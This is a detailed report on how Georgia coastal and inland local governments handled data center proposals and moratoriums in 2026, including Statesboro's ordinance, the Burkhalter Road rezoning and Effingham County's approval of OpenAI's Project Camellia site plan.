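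According to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026), Dull worried in the letter that a data center's water use could affect the area's aquifers, and that the local electrical system couldn't handle the extra load without raising costs or making the grid less stable for residents and the base. He also wrote that a project of this size threatened local ecosystems in an area where dredging already strained "mission critical operations." The link to dredging is probably sediment, since clearing hundreds of acres can wash soil into waterways that the Navy has to keep deep enough for submarines.

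The concern about electricity is the hardest to assess without knowing how much power Tovey wanted. The risk to water depended heavily on the cooling system. Kingsland's March ordinance required closed-loop cooling, which would have greatly reduced the risk to the aquifers, but the city was preparing to suspend it.

Dull asked for a delay rather than a refusal, so that his team could study the effects on the base and coordinate with city staff. He had no vote on the rezoning, but his letter made it harder to dismiss the opposition as coming only from neighbors and environmental groups.

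Mayor C. Grayson Day Jr. replied on Facebook but did not agree to the delay. He said he valued the base's input and that the city examined all such requests closely. He also described an "overwhelming response from our constituents" and promised to give their views strong consideration.

On Monday 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to meet, the city posted a notice that Tovey had withdrawn the application. The notice gave no reason, and Tovey did not immediately comment.

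The Navy's letter may have persuaded Tovey to withdraw, but it arrived at the same time as strong public opposition and the city's doubts about its own ordinance, any of which could have been enough. Residents evidently expected the proposal to return. News4JAX's *‘We will be back’* (2026) described them rallying as the city reconsidered its rules. The withdrawal notice did not rule out a new application, and it is unclear whether Tovey still wants to build a data center there.

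### Kingsland's own moratorium

Spell recommended that the council adopt a moratorium at its meeting on 11 May. The draft resolution would suspend the March ordinance for 90 days and bar staff from accepting or processing applications specific to data centers. Meanwhile, the city would do more public outreach and consider amendments.

Without the halt on applications, suspending the ordinance would have removed the permit requirement, the setbacks and the noise limits while leaving developers free to apply under the older code.

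The draft still might not have required staff to turn away an application like Tovey's. Tovey had asked to rezone land for an industrial park, and a landowner could argue that such a request isn't specific to data centers. The council could refuse the rezoning even if staff accepted the application.

The council apparently adopted a moratorium. At Garden City's meeting in June, Beauvais said the application had "led to a moratorium from the city down there." The vote count and final terms are unclear. If the council passed the draft unchanged on 11 May and did not extend it, the moratorium ended on 9 August 2026.

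Kingsland would be in a better position than Savannah if its moratorium expired before the council finished its work. The draft suspended the March ordinance without repealing it, so those rules would presumably come back into force, while Savannah has none to fall back on. But their return would not fix any mistake in how the council adopted them. Adopting the ordinance again, with proper notice and a hearing, would be safer even if the text stayed the same.

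### Camden County's six months

The county commission voted on Tuesday 5 May, the day after Tovey's withdrawal. The Current later placed the vote in April, but its report at the time makes the May date clear. That report gives no vote count.

Commissioner Cody Smith wrote the three-page resolution and wanted it on the April agenda, but the commissioners were then dealing with what he called a "rushed-through" data center ordinance that needed more work. Smith said the county had no zoning or planning in place for anything that would use so many resources. He compared a moratorium to "hitting the emergency button" and said he ultimately couldn't say no to data centers.

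Smith also wanted advice from people who know about data centers but aren't consultants "whose whole business is getting data centers in places." The county could get some of that advice from local governments that already have rules, such as Bartow County.

The commissioners removed sections 4, 5, 6 and 7 from Smith's three-page proposal before adopting it. It is unclear what those sections said, so removing them may have made the moratorium either stricter or weaker. The commissioners may also have shortened the moratorium, since The Current had reported a day earlier that the proposal was for nine months.

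The moratorium covers only unincorporated land. "This would have no effect on what the cities do," Commissioner Ben Casey said at the meeting. The moratorium would have applied to only 146 of Tovey's 682 acres, and to none if Kingsland had annexed those 146 acres, so the city's decision mattered much more for his project than the county's did.

The moratorium's six months, counted from the vote, ended on 5 November 2026. There are no reports that the commissioners extended it, and it is unclear whether they finished the ordinance that Smith thought needed more work. If they did neither, developers can again apply to build data centers in unincorporated Camden under the zoning that Smith considered unprepared for them.

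### Glynn County's zoning

Glynn County added rules for data centers to its code as part of what it describes as a once-in-a-generation zoning update. The 235-page document covers everything from homes to industry. Brittany Dozier, the county's communications director, said the county wanted to be ready in case developers became interested.

Glynn County's two planning commissions, one for the mainland and one for the islands, voted unanimously at a joint meeting on 18 March to recommend setting the data center section aside. They suggested a 120-day moratorium while a working group strengthened the section, The Current reported.

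The county commission rejected that advice on 16 April and unanimously adopted the section with one change, a requirement to limit drinking water use through a closed-loop or similar cooling system. Port Wentworth's council had also overruled a unanimous planning commission four months earlier.

The planning commissions had the better argument. A 120-day moratorium starting on the day of the vote would have ended on 14 August, and because no proposals were waiting, the delay would have done the county little harm. The commissioners could also have passed the rest of the zoning update on schedule.

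#### What Glynn's rules require

A data center developer in Glynn County needs a special use permit, so the county commission votes on each project. The site must also be at least 50 acres.

Glynn's minimum lot size rules out a small data center on a few acres, which would probably cause the fewest problems, but allows a very large one on a big enough site. Savannah's moratorium does roughly the opposite by exempting most data centers below 10 MW. Glynn's minimum would keep data centers out of many built-up areas, but The Current noted that it makes rural areas the most likely to be affected.

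Residents and environmental groups objected most to the 50-foot setback. Recommended distances from homes generally range from 200 to 500 feet. The longer distances would be hard to apply on every side of a lot of Glynn's minimum size. On a square 50-acre lot, which is about 1,476 feet across, a 50-foot setback on every side leaves about 87% of the land for building, a 200-foot setback leaves 53%, and a 500-foot setback leaves 10%.

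This doesn't justify 50 feet beside a house. The county could require the longer distance only on the sides that face homes, as Kingsland did by measuring from residential zoning. A developer who needed more room could buy a larger site.

Opponents also criticized the lack of standards for noise, power use and stormwater. The commissioners could presumably address these issues through conditions on special use permits, but they would have to negotiate the conditions project by project. Kingsland's ordinance gave developers and neighbors a clearer idea of what to expect.

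The late change on cooling partly addresses the concern about water. But it refers to "potable water," so a developer planning to cool a data center with treated wastewater might argue that the limit doesn't apply. Using wastewater would matter less to the public, because it wouldn't reduce the drinking supply. The change also calls for "performance metrics" but doesn't specify a number of gallons.

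#### The dispute over public notice

County officials thought the complaints had come too late. Dozier said the data center provisions first appeared in a draft on 3 November 2025 and that the county refined them in public drafts on 17 February and 11 March 2026. One Hundred Miles answered that the county held four town halls on zoning in December and January and didn't discuss data center rules at any of them.

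Both accounts can be true. Anyone who read the whole draft in November could have found the section, but the town halls gave people no reason to look for it. The planning commissions' meeting also came only a week after the last draft. Since the county had no application to deal with, it could have held a fifth meeting on data centers alone.

Kat Montgomery, the South Coast advocate for One Hundred Miles, said Glynn "has not done the necessary planning work" to make data centers good neighbors. She wanted the ordinance to make clear whether residents or data centers would get power first in an emergency, and who would pay for new infrastructure.

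The county can address only some of this, since it doesn't control electricity rates or who loses power in a shortage. But it could ask a developer to pay for roads or water lines as a condition of approval, and to explain the project's power arrangements before the commissioners vote on a permit.

It is unclear whether Glynn has changed its data center rules since April.

### Jesup's feasibility study

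The data center feasibility study for Jesup, the seat of Wayne County, became public on 12 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The mayor has explained why the proposed data center is "not a done deal," according to the headline of a WJCL television report that Van Brimmer links to.

A feasibility study is an early step, and a city can complete one without receiving an application. The main facts are unclear from public reporting, including the site, the developer, the amount of power and whether the city was still pursuing the idea in early December. The reporting also doesn't establish whether officials had made any commitments before they released the study. If they hadn't, Jesup's residents learned about the idea at a much more useful time than Effingham's did.

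Either Jesup's council or Wayne County would decide on the project, depending on its exact location. There are no reports that either has adopted a moratorium.

### Liberty and McIntosh counties

Two counties between Savannah and Glynn County acted on data centers in the fall of 2026. Liberty County approved a 120-day moratorium on all data center permits and applications in October, according to the Coastal Courier's *County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers*. The county attorney, Kelly Davis, said no data centers were under way there. The moratorium should end around February 2027 unless the county extends it.

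It doesn't cover Liberty's cities, where developers were already making inquiries by late October.

McIntosh County, between Liberty and Glynn, chose permanent zoning rules. *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers* (Vimalanathan, 2026) reports that the county's commissioners approved a change requiring a special use permit and a public hearing for every data center. It is unclear whether they also adopted standards for noise, water and distance from homes.

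## Bulloch County and Statesboro

Bulloch County adopted a data center moratorium on 17 February 2026, six months before Savannah. The same day, the city council in Statesboro, the county seat, informally approved having its staff write rules to allow data centers. By early December, the county had extended its moratorium twice and still had no permanent rules. Statesboro had adopted an ordinance and rezoned a site for a data center, and opponents had gone to court to reverse the rezoning.

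Bulloch is inland, but reports on these measures usually group it with metropolitan Savannah or the coast. It borders Effingham County, and the coastal regional body reviews its largest projects, according to the county. In April, The Current, which covers the coast, counted Bulloch among 11 Georgia counties with moratoriums. In May, a Savannah business site ran Georgia CEO's *Bulloch County Extends Data Center Moratorium as Leaders Consider Zoning Changes* (2026).

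### The first 90 days

The February moratorium was for 90 days and covered data centers of every size in the unincorporated area. David Bennett, who chairs the county commission, had asked for it, saying he didn't want a developer to arrive before the county had zoning rules to protect residents. He also said more than once that nobody had discussed a data center with the county or its development authority.

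The closest the county's code came to regulating data centers was a section on cryptocurrency "server farms." It required two-phase immersion cooling, in which the computers sit in a fluid that boils and carries off their heat, and limited noise to 60 decibels beyond the property line (Bulloch County, 2022). County Attorney Jeff Akins told commissioners they could argue that the code already excluded other data centers because it didn't mention them. But he also called cryptocurrency operations a type of data center, which a developer could easily have used to rebut that argument.

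Commissioners heard two presentations that spring, the Statesboro Herald reported. The environmental group Ogeechee Riverkeeper warned that even a very large data center may create only 20 to 50 jobs, about as many as a fast-food restaurant, and that a major data center can use as much electricity as 350,000 households. At 650 homes per megawatt, that is about 540 MW, so the warning was about huge campuses. Mickey Daniell, an area manager for Georgia Power, was more optimistic.

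### Two votes on 5 May

On 5 May the commissioners voted 5–0 to extend the moratorium to 31 December, or until they adopted a zoning amendment on data centers or chose to end it. They then voted 5–0 to start writing a permanent ban. Commissioner Timmy Rushing was absent.

The second vote went against the work of county staff, who had published a draft ordinance for regulating data centers four days earlier. Frank Davis, a retired surgeon who sits on two county advisory committees, told the meeting that the draft had a lot of good ideas. He supported the longer moratorium but thought data centers could raise tax revenue without ruining the environment if the county regulated them well.

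Commissioner Toby Conner wanted to reject data centers outright rather than study them further. "I think we should just put the flat 'no' on this," he said, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026). Conner faced two challengers in the Republican primary two weeks later, and one of them, Frank Bedell, had just told the same audience that his answer on data centers was "N-O." The election made a cautious position harder to defend that night, but it doesn't prove that Conner was insincere, and he said he had received many phone calls.

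Commissioner Ray Davis feared that a data center's demand for electricity could lead to forced purchases of private land for power lines through eminent domain. He also worried about the aquifer and doubted that the tax revenue would make up for either problem.

Bennett said data centers weren't the "boogeyman" of social media and might lower everyone else's taxes. According to the Herald, he described a $40 billion project on 150 acres, while The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026) gives $20 billion. Even the lower figure equals OpenAI's whole investment in Effingham, which covers about nine times as much land, so his example was a poor guide to what Bulloch could expect.

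The county couldn't ban data centers by a simple vote because changing the zoning ordinance requires public notice and a planning commission recommendation, a process that usually takes two to three months. Staff and the planning commission eventually proposed deleting the cryptocurrency rules and every passage that might permit a data center, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch County scrubbing data center, crypto possibilities from zoning regs* (2026).

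### How the ban failed

The commissioners took up the proposed ban on 4 August and postponed it for about 30 days. The vote was 3–2, according to Direct Message News' *Bulloch County, Georgia did not reject a data center ban* (2026), which credits the Savannah television station WTOC. On 1 September they rejected the ban 4–3. The Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026) confirms the postponement and the final count.

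Rushing, Ray Davis and Ray Mosley voted to reject the ban. Conner, Nick Newkirk and Anthony Simmons voted against rejecting it, and Bennett broke the tie. Davis and Mosley had both voted in May to have the ban written, but that vote only began the process, and by September they had another option, so they hadn't necessarily reversed their positions.

Planning director James Pope had presented that option on 18 August. His draft would allow data centers only in overlay districts, an approach that Savannah is also considering. It would require:

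- a setback of 350 feet, rising to 500 feet where a data center on industrial land borders homes, farms or mixed-use property
- closed-loop cooling
- municipal water and sewer service
- noise testing before the building could open

The requirement for municipal service would keep data centers off private wells and would probably push them toward Statesboro and the county's other cities, where the pipes are. Testing noise at the finished building is a better safeguard than a developer's forecast. But a data center may get louder as its operator adds equipment, so one test before opening isn't enough.

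Newkirk, the ban's strongest supporter, cited advisory questions on the May primary ballots, in which 76% of Republican voters and 78% of Democratic voters opposed allowing data centers in the county. He also put a loudspeaker in front of Bennett and measured its sound from the far end of the room at 60 decibels, about the level he had recorded near Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis. The county's 2022 rules would have allowed a cryptocurrency farm to be that loud at its property line. His demonstration was a good argument for a lower limit, which the county could set without a ban.

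Bennett objected that an outright ban could get the county into legal trouble. He thought strict rules and careful siting could address residents' concerns instead. It is unclear what kind of legal claim he had in mind. Bulloch would have had little precedent for a ban, because no Georgia county had banned data centers as of that summer, according to the news outlet Capital B, though a few cities had.

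Newkirk had the stronger claim to public support. The ballot questions weren't binding, but such large majorities in both parties are hard to dismiss, and they opposed data centers in general, not just badly sited ones. If the commissioners eventually adopt something like Pope's draft, they will have to defend it to those voters.

### From 90 days to 16 months

On the night they rejected the ban, the commissioners agreed unanimously to create a working group of 21 citizens, three nominated by each board member. It first met eight weeks later with 15 members, recruited by five commissioners, and chose Frank Davis as its chair. One of its first priorities was to have the moratorium extended, according to the headline of the Statesboro Herald's *County Data Center Committee convenes, seeks moratorium extension as a priority* (2026). The moratorium was due to expire nine weeks after the meeting.

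On 1 December, after a public hearing, the commissioners voted 3–0 to extend the moratorium for another six months, with only a quorum present, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). If the six months run from 31 December, the moratorium will end on 30 June 2027. The pause, originally set for 90 days, will then have lasted more than 16 months, over twice the maximum Savannah set for its own.

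The commissioners' disagreement over whether to allow data centers at all, rather than the drafting, held the county up. Staff produced a set of regulations by 1 May, then the ban, then the overlay draft in August. Both sides can accept a longer moratorium. The three who voted for the December extension were Newkirk, who wanted the ban, and Davis and Mosley, who had voted it down. Savannah's council may be able to finish a study within a single 60-day extension, but that probably isn't enough time to settle a disagreement like this one.

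The extension also means the commission may have different members when it decides. Conner and Simmons, two of the three who opposed rejecting the ban, were up for election in 2026.

### Statesboro's ordinance

The county's votes did not apply inside Statesboro. The city had begun its own work on 22 January, when Mayor Jonathan McCollar, some council members and staff toured three data centers around Atlanta and met with Georgia Power. Planning director Justin Williams reported on the tour at the 17 February work session, according to the City of Statesboro's *Work Session Minutes* (2026). The council adopted an ordinance on 2 June.

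The largest site on the tour was a Meta campus near Social Circle, with 970,000 square feet of buildings on 285 acres. The group saw it only from outside, and McCollar said they heard no sound from it. Newkirk's readings in Memphis suggest that data centers can be noisy. The noise depends on the cooling and power equipment and the listener's distance from it, so a numerical limit is more useful than an impression from a visit.

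The planning commission had unanimously recommended a version that allowed "hyperscale" campuses of up to 200 acres. In May the council dropped the hyperscale campuses and kept only the smaller "edge" facilities, which are generally close to their users. At the June hearing a resident, Stephen McDaniel, called this a "smoke show," saying the city had proposed a large number so that 50 acres would sound modest. McCollar answered that the city has a 300-acre tract, so the larger limit could have mattered.

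The main provisions of the City of Statesboro's *Ordinance 2026-01* (2026) are:

- **Approval:** every data center needs a special use permit, in one of four office, commercial, mixed-use or light industrial districts.
- **Site:** the lot must be 10 to 50 acres. Hyperscale facilities are unlawful.
- **Distance:** buildings and outdoor equipment must stand 75 feet from homes, schools and similar places, with a 50-foot planted buffer.
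- **Water:** the data center must connect to city water and sewer, and any water-based cooling must be closed-loop or use recycled or non-potable water.
- **Noise:** the limit at a neighbor's property line is 50 dBA and 70 dBC, or the existing background level if that is higher.
- **Generators:** operators may run routine tests only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., for up to an hour.
- **Closure:** the developer must submit a plan for removing the equipment or a financial guarantee.

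The noise rule is one of the better ones in the region. The dBA scale gives little weight to low frequencies, while the dBC scale gives them much more, so the dBC limit addresses the hum that worried residents in Effingham. The exception for background noise weakens the rule beside a busy road, where a data center could be as loud as the traffic.

Statesboro's 75-foot setback is much weaker than the 500 feet from residential zoning that Kingsland and Port Wentworth generally require, or the 350-foot minimum in Pope's county draft. Statesboro does at least measure the setback to outdoor equipment, which Port Wentworth's draft didn't mention. Its closure rule is also weak because a developer can submit a plan without committing money to carry it out.

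The ordinance limits acreage but not electricity use. It limits the height of an edge facility to 65 feet but sets no maximum floor area. A data center well above Savannah's 10 MW threshold could therefore qualify as an edge facility, Statesboro's category for small data centers.

Statesboro is also more open than Savannah to data centers in existing buildings. It can waive its lot size, setback and buffer requirements for these projects if they meet the noise and water rules. City officials have repeatedly suggested a long-vacant Winn-Dixie shopping center as a site.

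### The argument over the city's ordinance

Business owner Noel Burnsed asked the council why it was considering data centers "if you don't even have somebody knocking at your door." McCollar said he liked to look ahead. City Manager Charles Penny said the ordinance did not give anyone the right to build, because the council could still refuse each permit. Councilman John Riggs said the ordinance put the city "in the driver's seat," the Statesboro Herald reported.

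McCollar said an edge facility could bring in about $2 million a year and ease the burden on taxpayers. He also said the water system could supply 4 million gallons a day beyond current use, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*. That would be ample for a typical closed-loop data center. Natural gas is a tighter constraint, since Penny said at the same meeting that the city's gas system was already at capacity.

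Resident Kiki Cannon said the council had heard "corporate propaganda" and had apparently not consulted academics or independent economists. Her point about sources has some merit, since the city's research relied on data center visits and Georgia Power. Councilwoman Shari Barr cast the only vote against. She wanted to know more about water use and wastewater first and didn't understand the rush.

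Statesboro leaders were already hearing inquiries about smaller data centers in April, according to the Statesboro Herald. No specific project was formally before the city on 2 June, but officials had had one in mind since May or earlier, according to the newspaper's *Burkhalter data center forecast, by DABC-ordered study, to bring $1.2B investment* (2026). In answer to Burnsed's question, they could have said that they had a project in mind without naming the developer.

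### The Burkhalter Road rezoning

That project is a two-story data center of about 230,000 square feet on Burkhalter Road, just inside the city limits. The owners of 4AM Development LLC, Bobby Bagwell and Charles Way, asked the city to rezone their 26.49 acres from high-density residential to office and business, one of the four districts where the new ordinance allows data centers. On 4 August, the planning commission voted 5–1 to recommend approval with conditions, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro city planning board recommends zoning change for Burkhalter Rd. data center* (2026). The county commissioners postponed their ban that evening.

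County staff would have had to refuse the project if it had been just across the city line. Some of the people most opposed to it lived outside the city and had no vote there. Tamara Wilson, a county resident, protested at the council meeting to support opponents living in Statesboro. The ordinance's noise limit protects "nearby" homes without saying that they must be inside the city, so neighbors in the unincorporated area may be able to rely on it.

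The developers said they wanted an alternative to more apartments in a fast-growing area with heavy traffic, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Burkhalter Road data center project grew out of developers’ wish for alternative* (2026). Effingham's county manager similarly argued that OpenAI's campus was preferable to more warehouses. But apartments would have provided housing and used far less power than a data center.

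A study of the project, ordered by the Development Authority of Bulloch County, projected $1.2 billion of investment over ten years. That figure was a rough guess, because part of the money would come from a company that would use the building, and the developers hadn't yet found one.

The data center's power use is also unclear. At the ratio of power to floor space that OpenAI plans in Effingham, the 230,000-square-foot building would need about 180 MW. A center serving ordinary business customers would probably need far less, but the city's ordinance doesn't rule out the higher figure. The building is less than half the 500,000 square feet that the Compute Law Blog gives as the threshold for regional review, so it may never be reviewed at that level.

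The council approved the rezoning on 18 August before a standing-room crowd, while protesters shouted and honked outside. The Statesboro Herald's *‘Vote them out’* (2026) pictures some of them later chanting "Vote them out!" An automated meeting summary by Govly (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists surveillance, the environment, property values and neighborhood character among the opponents' concerns. Surveillance may be on the list by mistake, because the council also extended a contract that night with Flock, a maker of license plate cameras.

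The rezoning passed 3–2, with McCollar breaking a tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). One of the five council seats was vacant. Since only Barr had opposed the ordinance in June, at least one member who had supported it must have voted against its first use.

The developers still need a special use permit. Penny said on 1 September that the city wouldn't consider one until it knew who would use the data center, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Penny* (2026). This condition is valuable because it stops a developer from keeping the user's name secret until after the vote, as OpenAI did in Effingham. But the council may find it awkward to refuse a permit for the use it rezoned the land to allow. A special election to fill the vacant seat was planned for November, so a fifth member may decide the matter.

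On 17 September eleven citizens and a nonprofit, Coastal Communities United, asked the Bulloch County Superior Court to reverse the rezoning (Statesboro Herald, *Eleven citizens and nonprofit group file legal challenge*, 2026). The owners of 4AM Development said the next week that they would go ahead anyway (Statesboro Herald, *Burkhalter Road data center developers intend to move forward*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. If the plaintiffs win, the land will presumably go back to residential zoning, where Statesboro's ordinance doesn't allow a data center. The ordinance will stay in force, however, and the developers could apply again.

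## Effingham County's own rules and postponed moratorium

On 17 November 2026 Effingham County's commissioners approved the preliminary site plan for OpenAI's campus and postponed a moratorium on later data centers until January 2027. Bulloch County, Savannah and apparently Chatham County had all adopted moratoriums by then. Effingham's commissioners had been discussing one for more than three months.

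### The first call for a moratorium

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, residents filled the Effingham County commission chambers and an overflow room, although Project Camellia wasn't on the agenda. Commissioner Beth Helmly asked for a full-day public meeting on the project that would also cover "a moratorium on further data centers at this time" and a new review of the county's ordinances, according to the Effingham Herald's *Project Camellia*.

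Helmly proposed a halt only on "further" data centers, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's. According to the residents who later sued the county, the commissioners gave final approval that same day to a zoning ordinance permitting data centers.

Chairman Damon Rahn supported the special meeting but rejected claims of a secret deal, saying the county had no agreements with OpenAI. County Manager Tim Callanan said the county's only action on the project since the announcement was issuing a zoning verification letter, a routine document confirming that a proposed use fits the zoning. The letter may matter more than he implied, since an official assurance can help a developer claim a vested right.

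Some residents wanted the commissioners to remove members of the industrial development authority, which had approved the deal. Rahn said they couldn't do that over a policy disagreement. Members serve four-year terms and leave early only if they resign, move out of their district or commit serious misconduct.

### What residents asked for on 29 August

The special meeting took place on a Saturday at the end of the month. The Current GA (2026) reported that neither Rahn nor anyone from OpenAI attended. Callanan spoke for about 90 minutes of the scheduled three hours, and a resident interrupted to tell him he was wasting their time. Close to 20 residents spoke. The commissioners let people speak well past the three-minute limit and stayed about 90 minutes late.

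John Smith, a leader of the nonprofit Protect Effingham Alliance, asked for an 18-month moratorium while the county reviewed its policies. "I know it won't impact Project Camellia," he said, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*. He thought the county had needed the protection six months earlier. Bulloch County adopted its first moratorium around then, while OpenAI was still negotiating in Effingham.

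Other speakers wanted changes to the project itself. Raymond Carver, who lives near the site, doubted that the planned vegetation would block enough noise. Carrie Weber, from a rural part of the county, said hurricanes already leave her area without power for 8 to 14 days. She feared longer outages if Georgia Power gave the data center priority. In response to concerns about battery fires, Callanan said OpenAI had discussed giving local emergency crews extra equipment and training.

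Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, apologized for keeping the project quiet. "I was wrong," he said, adding that he would handle it differently if he had another chance. He had previously defended the silence as a way to avoid scaring off OpenAI.

Burdette and Helmly both said the commission might consider a moratorium, and both wanted to make data centers a conditional use. Helmly saw a moratorium as time to write stronger ordinances. Burdette wanted the permanent change in addition to any temporary halt. That makes sense because Effingham's code permitted data centers by right, so a moratorium without new rules would only postpone the next project that met the existing standards.

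### New zoning rules

On 15 September, the commissioners discussed possible rule changes on noise, lighting and buffers. Staff hoped to bring the matter back in November, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Considers New Data Center Regulations* (2026).

Two members of the county's planning board, Neal Kessler and Lyndsay Smith, had already resigned over the summer after raising concerns about communication and what board members knew about the project, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Planning Board Resignations Raise Data Center Questions* (2026). OpenAI's land needed no rezoning, so the board had no such request to examine before the development authority committed to the deal.

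In October the commissioners advanced a wider update of the county's zoning. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026) reports that residents used the occasion to ask for stricter data center rules, conditional-use approval and possibly a moratorium. The commissioners adopted the Effingham County Zoning Ordinance on 3 November, according to Bryan County News' *In the region* (2026).

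That ordinance evidently did not make data centers a conditional use, because the commissioners took up a separate proposal to do so two weeks later. It is unclear whether the ordinance included any of the ideas from September on noise, lighting and buffers.

It is also unclear how the November ordinance relates to the one in the September lawsuit. The county may have taken the November ordinance through two meetings, in October and November, to make up for the hearings that the plaintiffs say it skipped. The ordinance could equally have been the next stage of an update that the county had been working on since at least 2025.

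The commission's rules require members to introduce a zoning change at one meeting and vote on it at a later one, so they could not vote on the conditional-use proposal before 3 December. It is unclear whether they adopted it then.

Even if they did, OpenAI wouldn't need a conditional use permit for the campus it has already proposed. A general noise ordinance might help the neighbors more, because a county can often limit the sound from a business that is already operating. The campus won't be running for at least a year, so the county has time to write an ordinance.

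### The berm and the first site plan vote

OpenAI still needed the commissioners to approve its site plan. Effingham's code requires a site plan for any nonresidential development on business or industrial land, as Barlett (2026) explained in *Site Plan (Second District)* to commissioners considering a logistics project that January. Project Camellia, which The Current GA ranks among the largest single campuses announced, would face the same kind of review as a warehouse.

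Callanan had expected the commissioners to consider the plan on 14 September, but it didn't reach them until Election Day, 3 November. Richard Modliszewski presented it for Octans GA LLC, OpenAI's affiliate. He called it preliminary and said OpenAI would settle many engineering details at the next stage, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026).

That didn't satisfy Burdette, who said the presentation was unclear and conflicted with what OpenAI's representatives had told him, especially about berms, the earth banks meant to reduce noise. He had expected one 20 feet high, with a curved acoustic wall if the site needed more protection. "I've been talking about a berm since day one," he said, according to Bryan County News. He said he couldn't support the plan if he couldn't get approval for "some dirt." He also wanted clearer assurances on safety, according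 to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026).

The commissioners voted unanimously to wait two weeks. Burdette was up for re-election that day, so he had an obvious reason not to approve the plan that evening. But his complaint was specific, and OpenAI could fix it.

### Approval on 17 November

OpenAI returned with a longer 20-foot berm and a planted buffer. It had also split the campus into six buildings instead of four without adding floor space, according to *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026). The campus would total about 4 million square feet, so the average building would shrink from roughly 1 million square feet to 670,000.

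Opponents packed the chambers and called out "shame, shame." Barbara Crowder, 89, told the commissioners that approving the project was a sin and that she hated to leave it as a legacy for her family. Burdette said the new plan put him "much more at ease" and that he often heard from constituents who supported OpenAI. He mentioned the free school lunches the company is paying for and the prospect of lower property taxes. The commissioners approved the plan unanimously, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

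The berm should help, but probably less with the low-frequency hum that residents complained about in August. Long sound waves bend over barriers more easily than short ones, and a 60-hertz hum has a wavelength of about 19 feet, nearly the height of the berm. A limit on low-frequency sound at the property line, like Statesboro's, would give residents a standard to check the noise against once the campus opens.

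It is unclear whether the commissioners attached formal conditions to their approval. The plan they approved shows the berm and the buffer, so the county has a good argument that OpenAI must build them. An approved plan is closer to the written obligations residents wanted than a statement at a meeting, but this one doesn't cover OpenAI's pledges on water use or community money.

The site plan review was the second of three, after the regional review. The county still has to review a detailed development plan before construction starts. The Effingham Herald reported that this last review covers wetlands, stormwater, land-disturbance permits and other applicable laws. OpenAI was already preparing the site in November and planned to begin construction in early 2027, which leaves little time for a difficult review.

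### Could the commissioners have refused?

Kenny Lak, a lawyer who lives in Rincon, gave the commissioners a large packet of research at the August workshop and told them "there is a way for you to refuse that site plan." He argued that the filing for the regional review lacked important information on environmental resources, water systems and waste. He also objected to putting large batteries on permeable soil above an area where water seeps into the aquifer. He said OpenAI should bear the consequences if the land was unsuitable, because the company could have researched the site's hydrology before choosing it.

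County officials described their role much more narrowly. Callanan told the Effingham Herald that the county had little to do with development decisions in the industrial park, where its code already permitted data centers. On that view, the commissioners could check that the layout met the county's buffer and setback requirements, but they couldn't reject a compliant plan just because they disliked data centers.

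Callanan's account fits the way permission by right normally works. Lak's argument doesn't really conflict with it, because he wanted the commissioners to refuse the plan over specific problems with the land. But the county examines wetlands and stormwater at the development plan stage, so commissioners could say that his evidence belonged there. That evidence would have been a better reason to postpone the vote than to refuse the plan for good.

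Approving the layout before the later review is still risky. If the review finds that the batteries or buildings are in the wrong places, OpenAI will have to redesign a campus that the commissioners have already endorsed, after spending more money. The regional commission advised the county in August to look at drainage and flood risk, and the commissioners could have asked for those results before they voted.

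The commissioners also had more bargaining power than Callanan's description suggests. Van Brimmer reports that officials challenged OpenAI to go beyond the county's design standards, and the company changed its plan after a two-week delay. The commissioners couldn't lawfully refuse a compliant plan, but they could ask for improvements while OpenAI waited for their vote. If they had held out longer, they might have won more, such as a numerical noise limit, or OpenAI might have sued.

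Water also gave the county leverage over developers. In the spring, before the public knew about OpenAI's plans, Callanan said every new development would need a water and sewer agreement "where we could set the terms," according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Weighs Data Center Interest in Southeast Georgia* (2026). He said the county would insist on closed-loop cooling. OpenAI has since promised to use it, and including that promise in the water agreement would make it enforceable without a zoning change.

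Callanan said at the time that the county had ample water. The Effingham Herald reported that Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles is less comfortable, because Effingham is in the same groundwater "red zone" as Port Wentworth, where saltwater threatens the aquifer. A cap on gallons per day would therefore be worth including in the agreement too.

### The moratorium waits until January

The commissioners said they postponed the moratorium on 17 November to hear from the cities in the county and to have the county's attorneys refine the legal language. The proposed moratorium would cover future data centers, but its length, its size threshold and the permits it would stop are unclear.

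The legal work is a fair reason for some delay, since Savannah's ordinance contradicts itself on small warehouse conversions and Effingham was already defending a lawsuit over how it adopted zoning rules. Waiting for the cities is harder to justify. Their views would help if they planned to adopt matching moratoriums, but the county doesn't need their agreement to act on unincorporated land, and it had been discussing a moratorium since August.

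Effingham had used a moratorium before. In August 2024 the commissioners stopped accepting certain rezonings while staff updated the zoning map and the county's long-term plans, according to Fernald's *Rezoning Moratorium Resolution* (2025). Effingham County's *Resolution No. 025-029* applied the halt to five residential districts and all planned developments until 18 November 2025 at the latest. In October 2025 staff proposed extending the moratorium for some districts but lifting it for the five residential ones.

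That earlier moratorium was in force when the commissioners added data centers to the table of permitted uses in January and April 2025. The county had paused new residential zoning because its rules might be out of date, but it allowed data centers by right with no size limit. This was probably an oversight, since the county had borrowed a fairly standard list of uses.

The old resolution stopped rezonings, which a data center on Effingham's industrial land doesn't need, so the attorneys couldn't just copy it. To affect projects on that land, a new moratorium would have to stop site plans, building permits or both, as Savannah's does.

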